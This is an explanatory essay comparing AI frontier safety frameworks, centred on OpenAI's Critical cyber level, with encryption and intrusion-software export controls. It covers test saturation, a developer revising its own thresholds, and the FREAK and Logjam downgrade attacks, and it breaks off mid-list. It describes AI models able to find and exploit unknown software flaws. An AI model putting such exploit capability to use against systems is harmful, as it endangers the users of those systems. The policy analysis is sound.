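# Whether fixed capability thresholds for dual-use AI stay meaningful as systems improve

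## What a capability threshold is, and how one can lose its meaning

A capability threshold is a stated level of what a product or an AI model can do, above which different rules or safeguards apply. Governments have written such thresholds into export law for decades, and the companies that build the most advanced AI models have included them in their safety policies since 2023. Some thresholds are much easier to check than others. Encryption software with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits can fall under export control in about forty states, and anyone with the product's specification can check the key length. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI reserves the label "Critical" for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. To find out whether a model can do this, testers have to have it attempt attacks,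 and a poor result may only mean that they gave it too little help.

Encryption and hacking ability are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian or defensive uses as well as military or harmful ones. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity and has begun to fix. An intruder with the same list could have used it to attack Firefox users. A ban would take such a tool from defenders too, so governments and developers usually set a threshold instead. Products below it circulate freely, while those above it require a licence, added safeguards or limits on who gets access.

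### Export control lists and frontier safety frameworks

Export controls require sellers to obtain a government licence before they send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The lists describe items by their technical characteristics, so many entries contain a threshold. One country's list achieves little if a neighbour sells the same thing freely, so exporting states coordinate. For conventional arms and dual-use goods, they coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of four such regimes that Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues describe in *The export control regimes*. The Arrangement began in 1996, and its members keep common lists, which they change by consensus at a yearly plenary meeting. These agreements are binding only politically, and each member must then write the changes into its own law.

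In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does that job. Wassenaar's members agreed on a set of changes in December 2015, and BIS published the matching American rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), the following September. Much of the rule is routine upkeep. For example, BIS raised the threshold for controlling know-how about digital signal processors, chips that handle sound and radio signals, from four arithmetic results per cycle to eight, in line with progress in the technology.

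In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets capability thresholds for its models and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still counted six firms that had promised a framework but not published it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

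### The five parts of a threshold

A threshold has a parameter (the quantity it is stated in), a level, a consequence of crossing it, a party that does the measuring, and a party that may revise it.

| Part | Encryption export control | OpenAI's Critical cyber level |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Key length in bits | What the model can do in cyber operations, in words |
| Level | More than 56 bits | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance |
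| Consequence | The exporter needs a licence or must meet the conditions of a licence exception | OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development and before release |
| Who measures | The exporter | OpenAI |
| Who may revise | Wassenaar members by consensus, then each government | OpenAI |

A numerical parameter can still be hard for outsiders to check. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capability, which it wants to base on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A value of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely continuations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI's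 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

The threshold level turns a continuous scale into a yes-or-no test. Jackson and colleagues object that AI developers often define this level with words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which two honest readers can apply differently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A threshold defined by encryption key length easily meets that standard.

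Some consequences of crossing a threshold are more serious than others. If a product is above an export threshold, a licence exception, which is a standing permission with stated conditions, may already cover the sale. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached its Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

An exporter often classifies its own product, and an official who doubts the classification can count the bits again. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which top management may approve or reject. The results depend on how testers elicit the model's capabilities. Elicitation includes the prompting, tools, training and computing power they use to draw out the most the model can do. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a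 lower bound on what users may later get from the model.

A developer can also amend its framework much more easily than states can amend the rules of an export control regime, because it doesn't need any other party's agreement. In 2017 the US delegation to the Missile Technology Control Regime, another of the four export control regimes, reportedly proposed looser treatment for drones slower than 650 kilometres per hour. The change would have added speed as a parameter and needed the agreement of all 35 members, which Bauer and colleagues were unsure the United States could get.

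### What "fixed" means

A fixed threshold keeps the same stated level until someone formally changes it. For example, the signal-processor control was fixed at four results per cycle, then at eight after the 2016 rule.

A relative threshold is defined by comparison with something that changes, so it moves without any amendment. Amazon's framework, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, refers to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so the threshold rises whenever somebody publishes a better tool. OpenAI's High level for biology is not relative in this sense, because OpenAI judges it against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Jackson and colleagues also warn that malleable definitions could produce "ever-shifting thresholds" even if nobody edits the text.

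Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for instance, cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues give an AI example in which cybercriminals' use of a model must not raise the probability of X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. That is, p₁ − p₀ ≤ Y, where p₀ is the probability of that damage without the model and p₁ is the probability with it.

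Nobody can yet estimate p₁ reliably, and a risk threshold would also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capability would push the risk past that point, and rely mainly on that capability as its threshold.

Suppose the risk r from a model depends on its capability c, the state of defences d, and what other suppliers already offer, s. Someone who accepts a risk of at most R sets the capability threshold at c*, where r(c*, d, s) = R given the defences and market at the time. If d or s later changes, R may still be the right limit even though c* no longer corresponds to it.

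Computing power is a less direct proxy for harm than capability is. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can forecast and count operations long before anyone can test the finished model. But the count is a poor measure of what the model can do, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

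### When a threshold is meaningful

A threshold can stay in force long after it has stopped being useful. Whether it is still meaningful comes down to three tests:

- Sorting: the threshold separates cases that call for different treatment.
- Danger: crossing it still marks a change in danger.
- Consequence: when a product or model crosses it, the stated consequence follows.

The 2016 export rule contains examples of thresholds with the first two problems. BIS raised the limit for digital data recorders so that it would not catch mostly commercial products, which is a sorting problem. It dropped certain seals and gaskets from the list because testing had shown that their fluorine content did not give them the heat and chemical resistance officials had assumed, so the danger had never existed. It also removed a type of chip-etching machine after a finding of foreign availability, meaning that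 buyers could get comparable machines from suppliers outside the controls.

Jackson and colleagues hold that thresholds "are only meaningful if they are connected to actionable policy and procedural decisions". Those decisions may be only partly specified. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that OpenAI's 2025 framework had not yet worked out the company's response to Critical capabilities. The framework still called for halting development in the meantime, but OpenAI had not yet written down the safeguards that would allow it to resume.

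### The argument that fixed thresholds lose their meaning

Several separate complaints about fixed thresholds add up to one argument:

1. As systems improve, nearly every new system ends up on the same side of the threshold.
2. The danger of a given capability changes with defences and with what other suppliers offer.
3. The tests that show whether a system has crossed the threshold stop telling systems apart.
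4. Whoever measures has a stake in the result and can rewrite the threshold.

Therefore a fixed threshold loses its meaning as systems improve.

Premise 1 is about sorting models. CNA reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, after rating its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High. If every later model in the line is also rated Critical, the label will no longer help customers or regulators tell those models apart.

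Premise 2 is about danger, and it restates in words what happens to c* when d and s change. Jackson and colleagues likewise write that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on mitigations and the threat landscape. An old threshold would become too strict if defences improved, and too lax if defenders became less prepared.

Premise 3 concerns saturation, the point at which models do so well on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent by November. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Once every new model scores near 100 percent, the exercises cannot show whether a model is just past a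 threshold or far beyond it. The threshold then becomes less useful for sorting models and for triggering consequences, because nobody can act on a crossing that the test does not detect.

Premise 4 is mainly about what happens when a developer finds its own model above a threshold. The developer may have to delay a product, but it can also change the rule requiring the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra, then an unreleased model, had come near the Critical level. A rewrite may tighten or loosen the rules. The premise requires only that the same company both measures the model and edits the rules.

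The four premises are independent, and only the first two concern the threshold being fixed. A saturated test or a measurer with a financial stake would undermine a relative threshold just as much.

The main reply is that a threshold is meant to trigger action when a system crosses it. Koessler and colleagues write that capability thresholds may serve as a "key trigger" for extra safety measures before a company takes a high-stakes step. Similarly, nearly everyone passes the minimum driving age, but it still determines when a person may start driving.

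On this view, premise 1 describes a threshold that has worked. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level. A defender of fixed thresholds would say that the threshold had by then served OpenAI's purpose, whatever later models score.

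Defending a threshold as a trigger addresses the complaint about sorting much better than it addresses the others. A trigger still needs a test that detects when a system crosses the threshold, a party willing to act on the result, and a response suited to the current danger. The defence also fits a developer's framework better than an export list. OpenAI must build safeguards for its first Critical model, but it can then reuse them for later ones. An export control applies separately to every product for as long as the entry stays on the list, so an official who defends it as a trigger must still explain why later products above the threshold need the same licence as the first.

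If systems keep improving, they eventually pass any single capability threshold, and further gains then trigger no new response. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would use a series of thresholds, requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each one.

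## Encryption export controls: a threshold set in key bits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and export officials have used its length as a threshold since the early 1990s. The current threshold in the control lists is 56 bits, set in 1998. Nearly every encryption product on sale today exceeds it, as expected from premise 1, yet most are exported from the United States without an individual licence. American officials kept the threshold but gradually changed what exporters have to do when a product exceeds it.

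### Key length and brute-force search

An encryption product encrypts a readable message using an algorithm, which is a fixed mathematical procedure, and a key. In a symmetric algorithm, the sender and the recipient use the same key. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can run a brute-force search, trying every possible key until one yields readable text. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. According to Shehadeh's *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (1999), a 40-bit key has over one trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 72 quadrillion. The 16 extra bits multiply the number of keys by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

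In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine to show that 56-bit keys were too short to be secure. The foundation reported that the machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys per second. That July the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, trying every key of n bits takes 2ⁿ / (9 × 10¹⁰) seconds, and finding the right one takes half that time on average.

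| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10²² | 13,300 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 436 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

A government could afford many such machines, or faster ones, so it could break 64-bit keys too. Extra money makes no practical difference with 128-bit keys, because even a machine a billion times faster would need 120 billion years to break one.

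Public-key, or asymmetric, algorithms use a pair of keys, one of which the owner publishes. An attacker can work backwards from the published key, for example by factoring a large number. That is much quicker than trying every key, so public keys have to be longer than symmetric keys to be equally secure. Export lists treat a 512-bit key for RSA, the best-known algorithm based on factoring, as equivalent to a 56-bit symmetric key. For elliptic-curve algorithms, a newer public-key family, the listed level is 112 bits. The best general attack on them takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, which is 2⁵⁶ steps for a 112-bit key.

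A long key does not guarantee security. Shehadeh cites students at the University of California, Berkeley, who found the encryption in Netscape's web browser easy to break because its keys were not random enough. The export threshold does not account for such flaws because it depends only on key length, however poor the algorithm. Gustavsson and Latour (2023) made this point in slides for a security conference, correcting a belief that the alleged weakness of TEA1, a cipher for the TETRA radios that many police forces use, meant companies could export it freely.

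*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, a January 1996 paper by Matt Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to stay secure for 20 years. The higher figure allowed for faster computers. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in 20 years, and each doubling means a key needs one more bit to give the same protection. That accounts for most of the gap between 75 and 90. Over the next few years, governments wrote thresholds of 56 and 64 bits into export rules, lower than either recommendation and with no schedule for raising them.

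### Short keys as a condition of export, 1990–1998

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies treated encryption as a munition. The US State Department licensed exports with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. If a foreign buyer used a product that the NSA could not break, the agency could not read what the buyer sent with it. A limit on key length let American firms sell encryption abroad while keeping those messages readable to the NSA.

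The figure of 56 bits came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in the 1970s for its unclassified data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM had completed a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971 but reportedly offered the government a 56-bit version after discussions with the NSA. The agency certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the cipher had no mathematical weakness. Critics pointed to the shortened key, which a brute-force search could find with enough computing power even if the cipher had no such weakness. One author suggested that the NSA would not want manufacturers to sell an unbreakable cipher around the world.

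In the early 1990s the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed exports of some DES software to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to financial institutions, which clearly needed it and worried the government less.

In October 1996, the Clinton administration announced that it would move control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop a key recovery system within two years. In key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key or some other means of unlocking the data, which investigators can use when the law permits. Companies could export products that already had key recovery with keys of any length. The administration was therefore willing to give up the limit on key length in exchange for another way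 of reading the messages.

Business, consumer and privacy groups objected to the government deciding who would hold the spare keys and who could use them. In 1998 the administration gave way on the central point and let companies export 56-bit products to all but embargoed and terrorist-listed countries after a single review, without having to promise to develop key recovery. It extended the easier treatment of banks to insurers, health care providers and, with some restrictions, online merchants. American companies could also send products of any key length to most of their foreign subsidiaries. In the same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key, showing that a private group could defeat 56-bit encryption.

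In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the key-length thresholds that later control lists reused. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* of the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) explains that members previously had to control encryption products however weak they were. After the change, products with keys of 56 bits or less were no longer controlled. The limit was 64 bits for mass-market products, which anyone can buy from ordinary retailers.

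The 64-bit limit relaxed the controls on hardware and tightened them on software. The Wassenaar lists had previously exempted mass-market software regardless of key length, which the United States considered a loophole. American rules were already stricter than the common lists, so foreign companies could sell strong mass-market programs that their American rivals could not. The United States wanted the other members to accept a limit, and in exchange hardware makers gained an exemption that had covered only software.

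### Security and foreign availability

Officials said the controls had two main purposes, to let police read the messages of terrorists and drug smugglers and to keep strong cryptography from hostile states. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that more and more countries could produce sophisticated encryption. It argued that the controls could still work because most of these countries shared American security concerns and a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

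The strongest security argument for the controls rests on the concentration of suppliers. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so if a few large companies shipped short keys by default, much foreign traffic would stay readable, even though a careful criminal could find stronger encryption.

American companies argued that the rules cost them sales without preventing anyone from getting strong encryption. They said separate domestic and export versions were impractical to build, so the limits restricted domestic products too. They also argued that legitimate users abroad lost access to strong American encryption. Shehadeh cites a June 1999 count by Lance Hoffman and colleagues that found 149 more foreign encryption products than in December 1997. He concludes that Wassenaar, which cannot compel its members, was an ineffective way to control encryption, and he recommends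 raising the threshold to at least 128 bits.

US law would normally have made foreign availability relevant to the decision. BIS later removed a chip-etching machine from its list because of foreign availability. But President Clinton exempted encryption from the relevant provisions by an executive order of 15 November 1996. The order stated that encryption exports could harm national security even where buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, and that nobody could examine the facts about foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it.

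As a result, outsiders could not test the government's claim. Hoffman's count of products supports industry's position but provides little evidence of how many people used them. It does not show whether weak American defaults still gave the NSA useful access in 1999.

Officials nevertheless responded to foreign competition. The Bureau of Export Administration described its new framework of 2000 as a response to developments in the international market. That January, the bureau promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and certain other countries. In October, it let companies export most products to the EU and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the bureau.

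The controls were also becoming harder to enforce. In 2000, a company called BMC Engineering commented that they were unenforceable for internet sales because a seller could not verify who the buyer was. The bureau admitted that open-source programs were harder to control than proprietary ones. Courts also disagreed about whether the government could restrict the publication of source code. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a decision striking down the Commerce Department's rules as an unconstitutional restraint on speech, while other courts rejected similar challenges.

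### From a key limit to a product review, 2000–2010

In September 1999 the administration announced that it would stop using key length to decide which private customers could buy American encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January 2000. Licence exception ENC, the standing permission for encryption, let companies export products of any key length to individuals and businesses after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The exporter could ship to non-government customers if the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of a complete request.

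The bureau created a separate category for retail products, which companies could also sell to foreign governments. To decide whether a product counted as retail, officials looked at what it did, how many copies the company sold, how it distributed them, and how much help customers needed. Sales of other products to governments still required a licence, although the bureau said it might look favourably on civil uses. For open-source code, a company only had to send the bureau a copy or its internet address.

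A company that lengthened the keys in a product that had already passed review did not need a second review. A corporate official only had to certify in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. A firm could therefore move an approved product from 56-bit to 128-bit keys by letter, even though this made a brute-force search about 5 × 10²¹ times longer.

In the 2000 fiscal year, the bureau rarely refused an export under the remaining licence requirements. It processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37 percent fewer than the year before. It approved 842 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, denied 9 and returned 243 without a decision. Between mid-January and the end of September, it also reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits and classed 65 percent of them as retail. Since all of these items were above the threshold, the bureau's review determined which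 ones counted as retail.

On 6 June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) made products above 64 bits eligible for mass-market treatment for the first time, in line with a change to the Wassenaar lists. Companies could then export them to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review. The American rules kept the 64-bit threshold, but used it to decide which mass-market products needed that review rather than which products qualified for mass-market treatment.

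In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also ended most of the 30-day reviews. For less sensitive products, a company could register with BIS, export immediately and report its products each year. The old 64-bit threshold then determined whether a mass-market product needed a registration or a classification request. BIS has since abolished the registration, but self-classification and annual reports remain.

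### Who classifies what today

An exporter first checks whether its product exceeds the threshold. *Key Length*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the thresholds as 56 bits for symmetric algorithms, 512 bits for RSA and similar public-key algorithms, and 112 bits for elliptic curves. A product that does not exceed them falls outside this entry, though another entry may still cover it. Almost all modern products exceed them, and their treatment then depends on the type of product.

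The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, in the version of February 2025, sets out these categories:

| Product | Who classifies it | What the exporter files |
|---|---|---|
| Finished mass-market product with standard encryption, such as a messaging app | The exporter | No regular report |
| Ordinary business product, or a component of a mass-market product | The exporter | One report a year |
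| Specialised chips, code libraries and toolkits; most products with non-standard encryption | BIS | A classification request |
| Digital forensics; automated analysis of network weaknesses | BIS | A classification request and two sales reports a year |
| High-capacity network equipment; unpublished source code; products customised for governments; tools for breaking into networks | BIS | A classification request and two sales reports a year |

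When BIS classifies a product, the exporter fills in a technical questionnaire and usually waits 30 days, though in most cases it can ship to a list of favoured countries at once. For products in the last row of the table, sales to many foreign governments also need a licence. The exception does not cover exports to the most heavily embargoed countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *License Exception ENC* confirms that a company can classify its own product if the product falls outside the special categories. The company can still ask BIS to classify it, and can then leave it out of the annual report. If the product also meets the mass-market conditions, it moves to a separate list entry, free of the encryption and national-security controls. These conditions concern how the product is sold and whether customers can alter its encryption. A phone app can qualify but a bank's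 custom system cannot, even if both use the same 256-bit cipher.

Annual reports are due by 1 February and cover the previous calendar year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Self-Classification Report for Encryption Items* lists twelve fields, including the product's name, manufacturer, control category and type, but none for key length. The exporter chooses the type from 49 options, including firewalls, email, routers and file encryption. The exporter sends the report to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

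Key length remains in a few of the conditions, usually alongside another criterion. Network equipment falls in the strictest category if its symmetric keys exceed 80 bits and it meets one of several capacity tests, such as encrypting at least 250 megabits per second across a wide-area network. Virtually all current equipment exceeds 80 bits, so its classification depends on the capacity tests. Products with symmetric keys of 64 bits or less are exempt from twice-yearly sales reports, but few modern products could use this exemption.

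BIS also regulates changes in key length much less strictly than other changes. A company that lengthens the keys in a product BIS has classified must report the new length before exporting it, but doesn't have to submit the product again. The company needs a new classification if it changes the algorithm, or if it raises the encrypted throughput enough to affect the product's eligibility. In the early 1990s, a longer key could have made the same product impossible to export.

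### FREAK and Logjam

The short keys of the 1990s remained in use after the export rules that had encouraged them ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on which algorithms to use. To comply with the export rules, software makers had included "export-grade" options with 512-bit public keys and 40-bit symmetric keys. Server operators who wanted to reach customers abroad had to support these options alongside the strong ones. Many left them on after 2000 because they caused no visible trouble.

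In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit key and its genuine signature. Because of a bug, several widely used browsers accepted the short key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key with roughly $100 of rented computing power and read or change the traffic. Many servers reused the same short key for long periods, so one factorisation could open many connections.

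Logjam, described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* by David Adrian and colleagues, followed in May 2015. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and exploited a weakness in the connection protocol itself. The attacker again tricked the server into using export-grade settings with 512-bit numbers. After a week of calculations for one such number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Some 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used that number, so the week of calculations let the researchers compromise connections to 7 percent of the sites that used secure connections among the million most popular websites.

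The victims included Americans using American websites, whom the export rules were never meant to expose. Companies had warned in the 1990s that they could not keep domestic and foreign products separate, and the two flaws confirmed this in a way that neither side had emphasised at the time. The damage came from the consequence attached to the threshold. As long as a longer key meant a licence or a refusal, companies had a reason to keep their products below the limit. The 56-bit level gives them almost no such reason today, because exceeding it usually requires a short report or nothing.

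Both flaws depended on 512-bit keys, and the control entry still exempts RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman keys of up to 512 bits. An attacker could cheaply break a product sold under that exemption today.

### Whether 56 bits lost its meaning

Premise 1 is correct about the 56-bit figure. In October 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, chose a successor to the DES encryption standard, with keys of 128 to 256 bits. Any product that follows the new standard exceeds the threshold by at least 72 bits, so the threshold cannot distinguish between such products.

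Regular updates would not have solved the problem. If officials had started at 56 bits in 1998 and added one bit every 18 months to match faster computers, the threshold would be about 75 bits in 2026 and would not reach 128 until 2106. Longer keys cost manufacturers very little, so the industry went straight from 56 bits to 128 instead of adding a bit at a time. A rising threshold suits a technology that improves gradually, such as computer hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised a performance limit for hardware more than fourfold in 2002.

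Crossing 56 bits no longer marks a meaningful change in danger. In the early 1990s, longer keys could put a foreign buyer's messages out of the NSA's reach. Now 56-bit and 57-bit keys are both breakable, and the 128-bit and 256-bit keys that people actually use are both beyond any brute-force search. Crossing the threshold still triggers export controls, but for most products the requirement has shrunk from a licence to paperwork.

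The threshold now brings nearly all encryption into one system, in which BIS sorts products by function, customer and sales channel. The government learns which products companies export, examines the sensitive ones and can refuse some sales to foreign governments. That last power preserves part of the original security purpose. The fixed number gave officials a stable legal starting point, but it stayed usable mostly because they rewrote the rules around it. If they had left the 1996 conditions attached to 56 bits, the same number would have blocked exports of nearly all modern encryption.

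The system also doesn't depend on this particular number. Before December 1998, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled encryption of every strength, and a list with no minimum key length would cover almost the same products today. Members can delete entries that no longer matter. At a recent plenary, they dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems because they judged them to have no military significance. They may have kept the encryption entry because it still gives them information and some control over sensitive sales, or because no member has pressed hard enough to change it, but the public record does not show which.

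For the newest algorithms, the Wassenaar members have stopped using a number. Large quantum computers will probably break today's public-key encryption if anyone builds them, so companies have begun to sell "post-quantum" algorithms designed to resist them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) that these algorithms were spreading through commercial products without falling under any Wassenaar control. Experts had not settled how to compare their strength with that of older algorithms. BIS therefore replaced the phrase about 56 bits "or equivalent" in the main control text with the term "described security algorithm", which the list defines separately. BIS was still correcting a leftover use of the old phrase in December 2020.

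The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, a control list that uses the Wassenaar wording, keeps thresholds of 56, 512 and 112 bits for older algorithms. It identifies post-quantum algorithms by the mathematical problems they rely on, with no minimum size, so it controls weak versions as well as strong ones. Dropping the number has not kept the list up to date. In July 2025, its examples still included Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, a method whose smallest proposed version Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core.

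## Controls on hacking software: a threshold set in words

Officials can measure encryption by its key length in bits, but hacking software has no comparable measure. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, may be only a few lines long. It may give access to millions of phones and stop working a week later, once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, so its size and speed don't show how dangerous it is. When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their control lists in 2013, they described what the tools do and set no numerical threshold.

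The description covered so much ordinary security work that the United States did not settle its own version of the controls until 2022. American officials kept the description and added rules about who may receive the tools and for what purpose.

### What the 2013 controls cover

The Arab Spring drew attention to Western companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes the campaign that followed. Human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said had enabled the torture of dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed the government to keep repressive regimes from buying software that intercepts email, instant messages and webcam images. In 2013, the British and French governments negotiated two additions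 to the Wassenaar export control lists. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a network, and the other covers tools connected with "intrusion software".

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software:

- Evasion: someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective countermeasures of a computer or other device that can connect to a network.
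- Effect: it extracts data, changes data, or alters the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques, such as isolating a program from the rest of the system (sandboxing), that keep a device from running hostile code. The definition leaves out debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track a lost device. It doesn't distinguish between levels of capability, so a crude program that evades one antivirus product meets it as fully as spyware that can take over any current phone.

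The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They listed what people need to make and use it:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software specially designed or modified for the same tasks
- technology for developing intrusion software, where "technology" means technical know-how, such as designs, instructions or research findings

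FinFisher, a surveillance product marketed to secret police agencies, shows how this two-step design works. The spyware it hides on a target's computer is intrusion software, which is not on the list, but the system that installs and communicates with that spyware is. Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal site Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in such large systems without restricting the exploits and rootkits that security researchers use (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). A surveillance system takes a lot of labour and supporting software to build, so a control on the system should not affect a researcher with a single exploit.

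Just Security doubted that the wording achieved this. An auditor who tests a company's defences with a rootkit needs some code to install it, perhaps one line that names the file. If that code is "specially designed" to deliver intrusion software, it is a controlled item. The entry for know-how is even harder to limit, because it applies to the development of intrusion software itself. On a literal reading, a researcher could send a finished exploit abroad without a licence but would need one to explain how to build it.

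### The 2015 proposal and its withdrawal

In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version of the controls in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would have applied. BIS said the controls covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weaknesses in a client's network by attacking it at the client's request. It also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled know-how.

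BIS planned to look favourably on some applications, including those for sales to the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments. It would have considered most others case by case, taking human rights into account. But it would normally have refused a licence for any product that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

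The proposal drew almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said the entries were too broad and failed to describe the items governments wanted to control. They also objected to the number of licences legitimate business would need, and warned that the control on know-how could cripple security research. Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition covered their own products, because protective software also hooks into a system and modifies its code.

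The objection about research was the most serious. Defenders learn to stop attacks by studying working exploits, often with colleagues in other countries. An analyst who finds an attack in progress may want help from a foreign specialist the same day, but a licence application would take far too long. BIS expected to issue broad licences covering much routine trade, but those would have helped established companies more than independent researchers.

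The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, after criticism from a House committee, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls from the Wassenaar lists. Removal required all 40 other members to agree, and in December they refused even to narrow the wording.

### The exemptions of December 2017

The American delegation returned in 2017 with technical advisers from the security industry, and the members agreed on three main changes:

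- The entries for equipment and software now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had referred to operating it or communicating with it.
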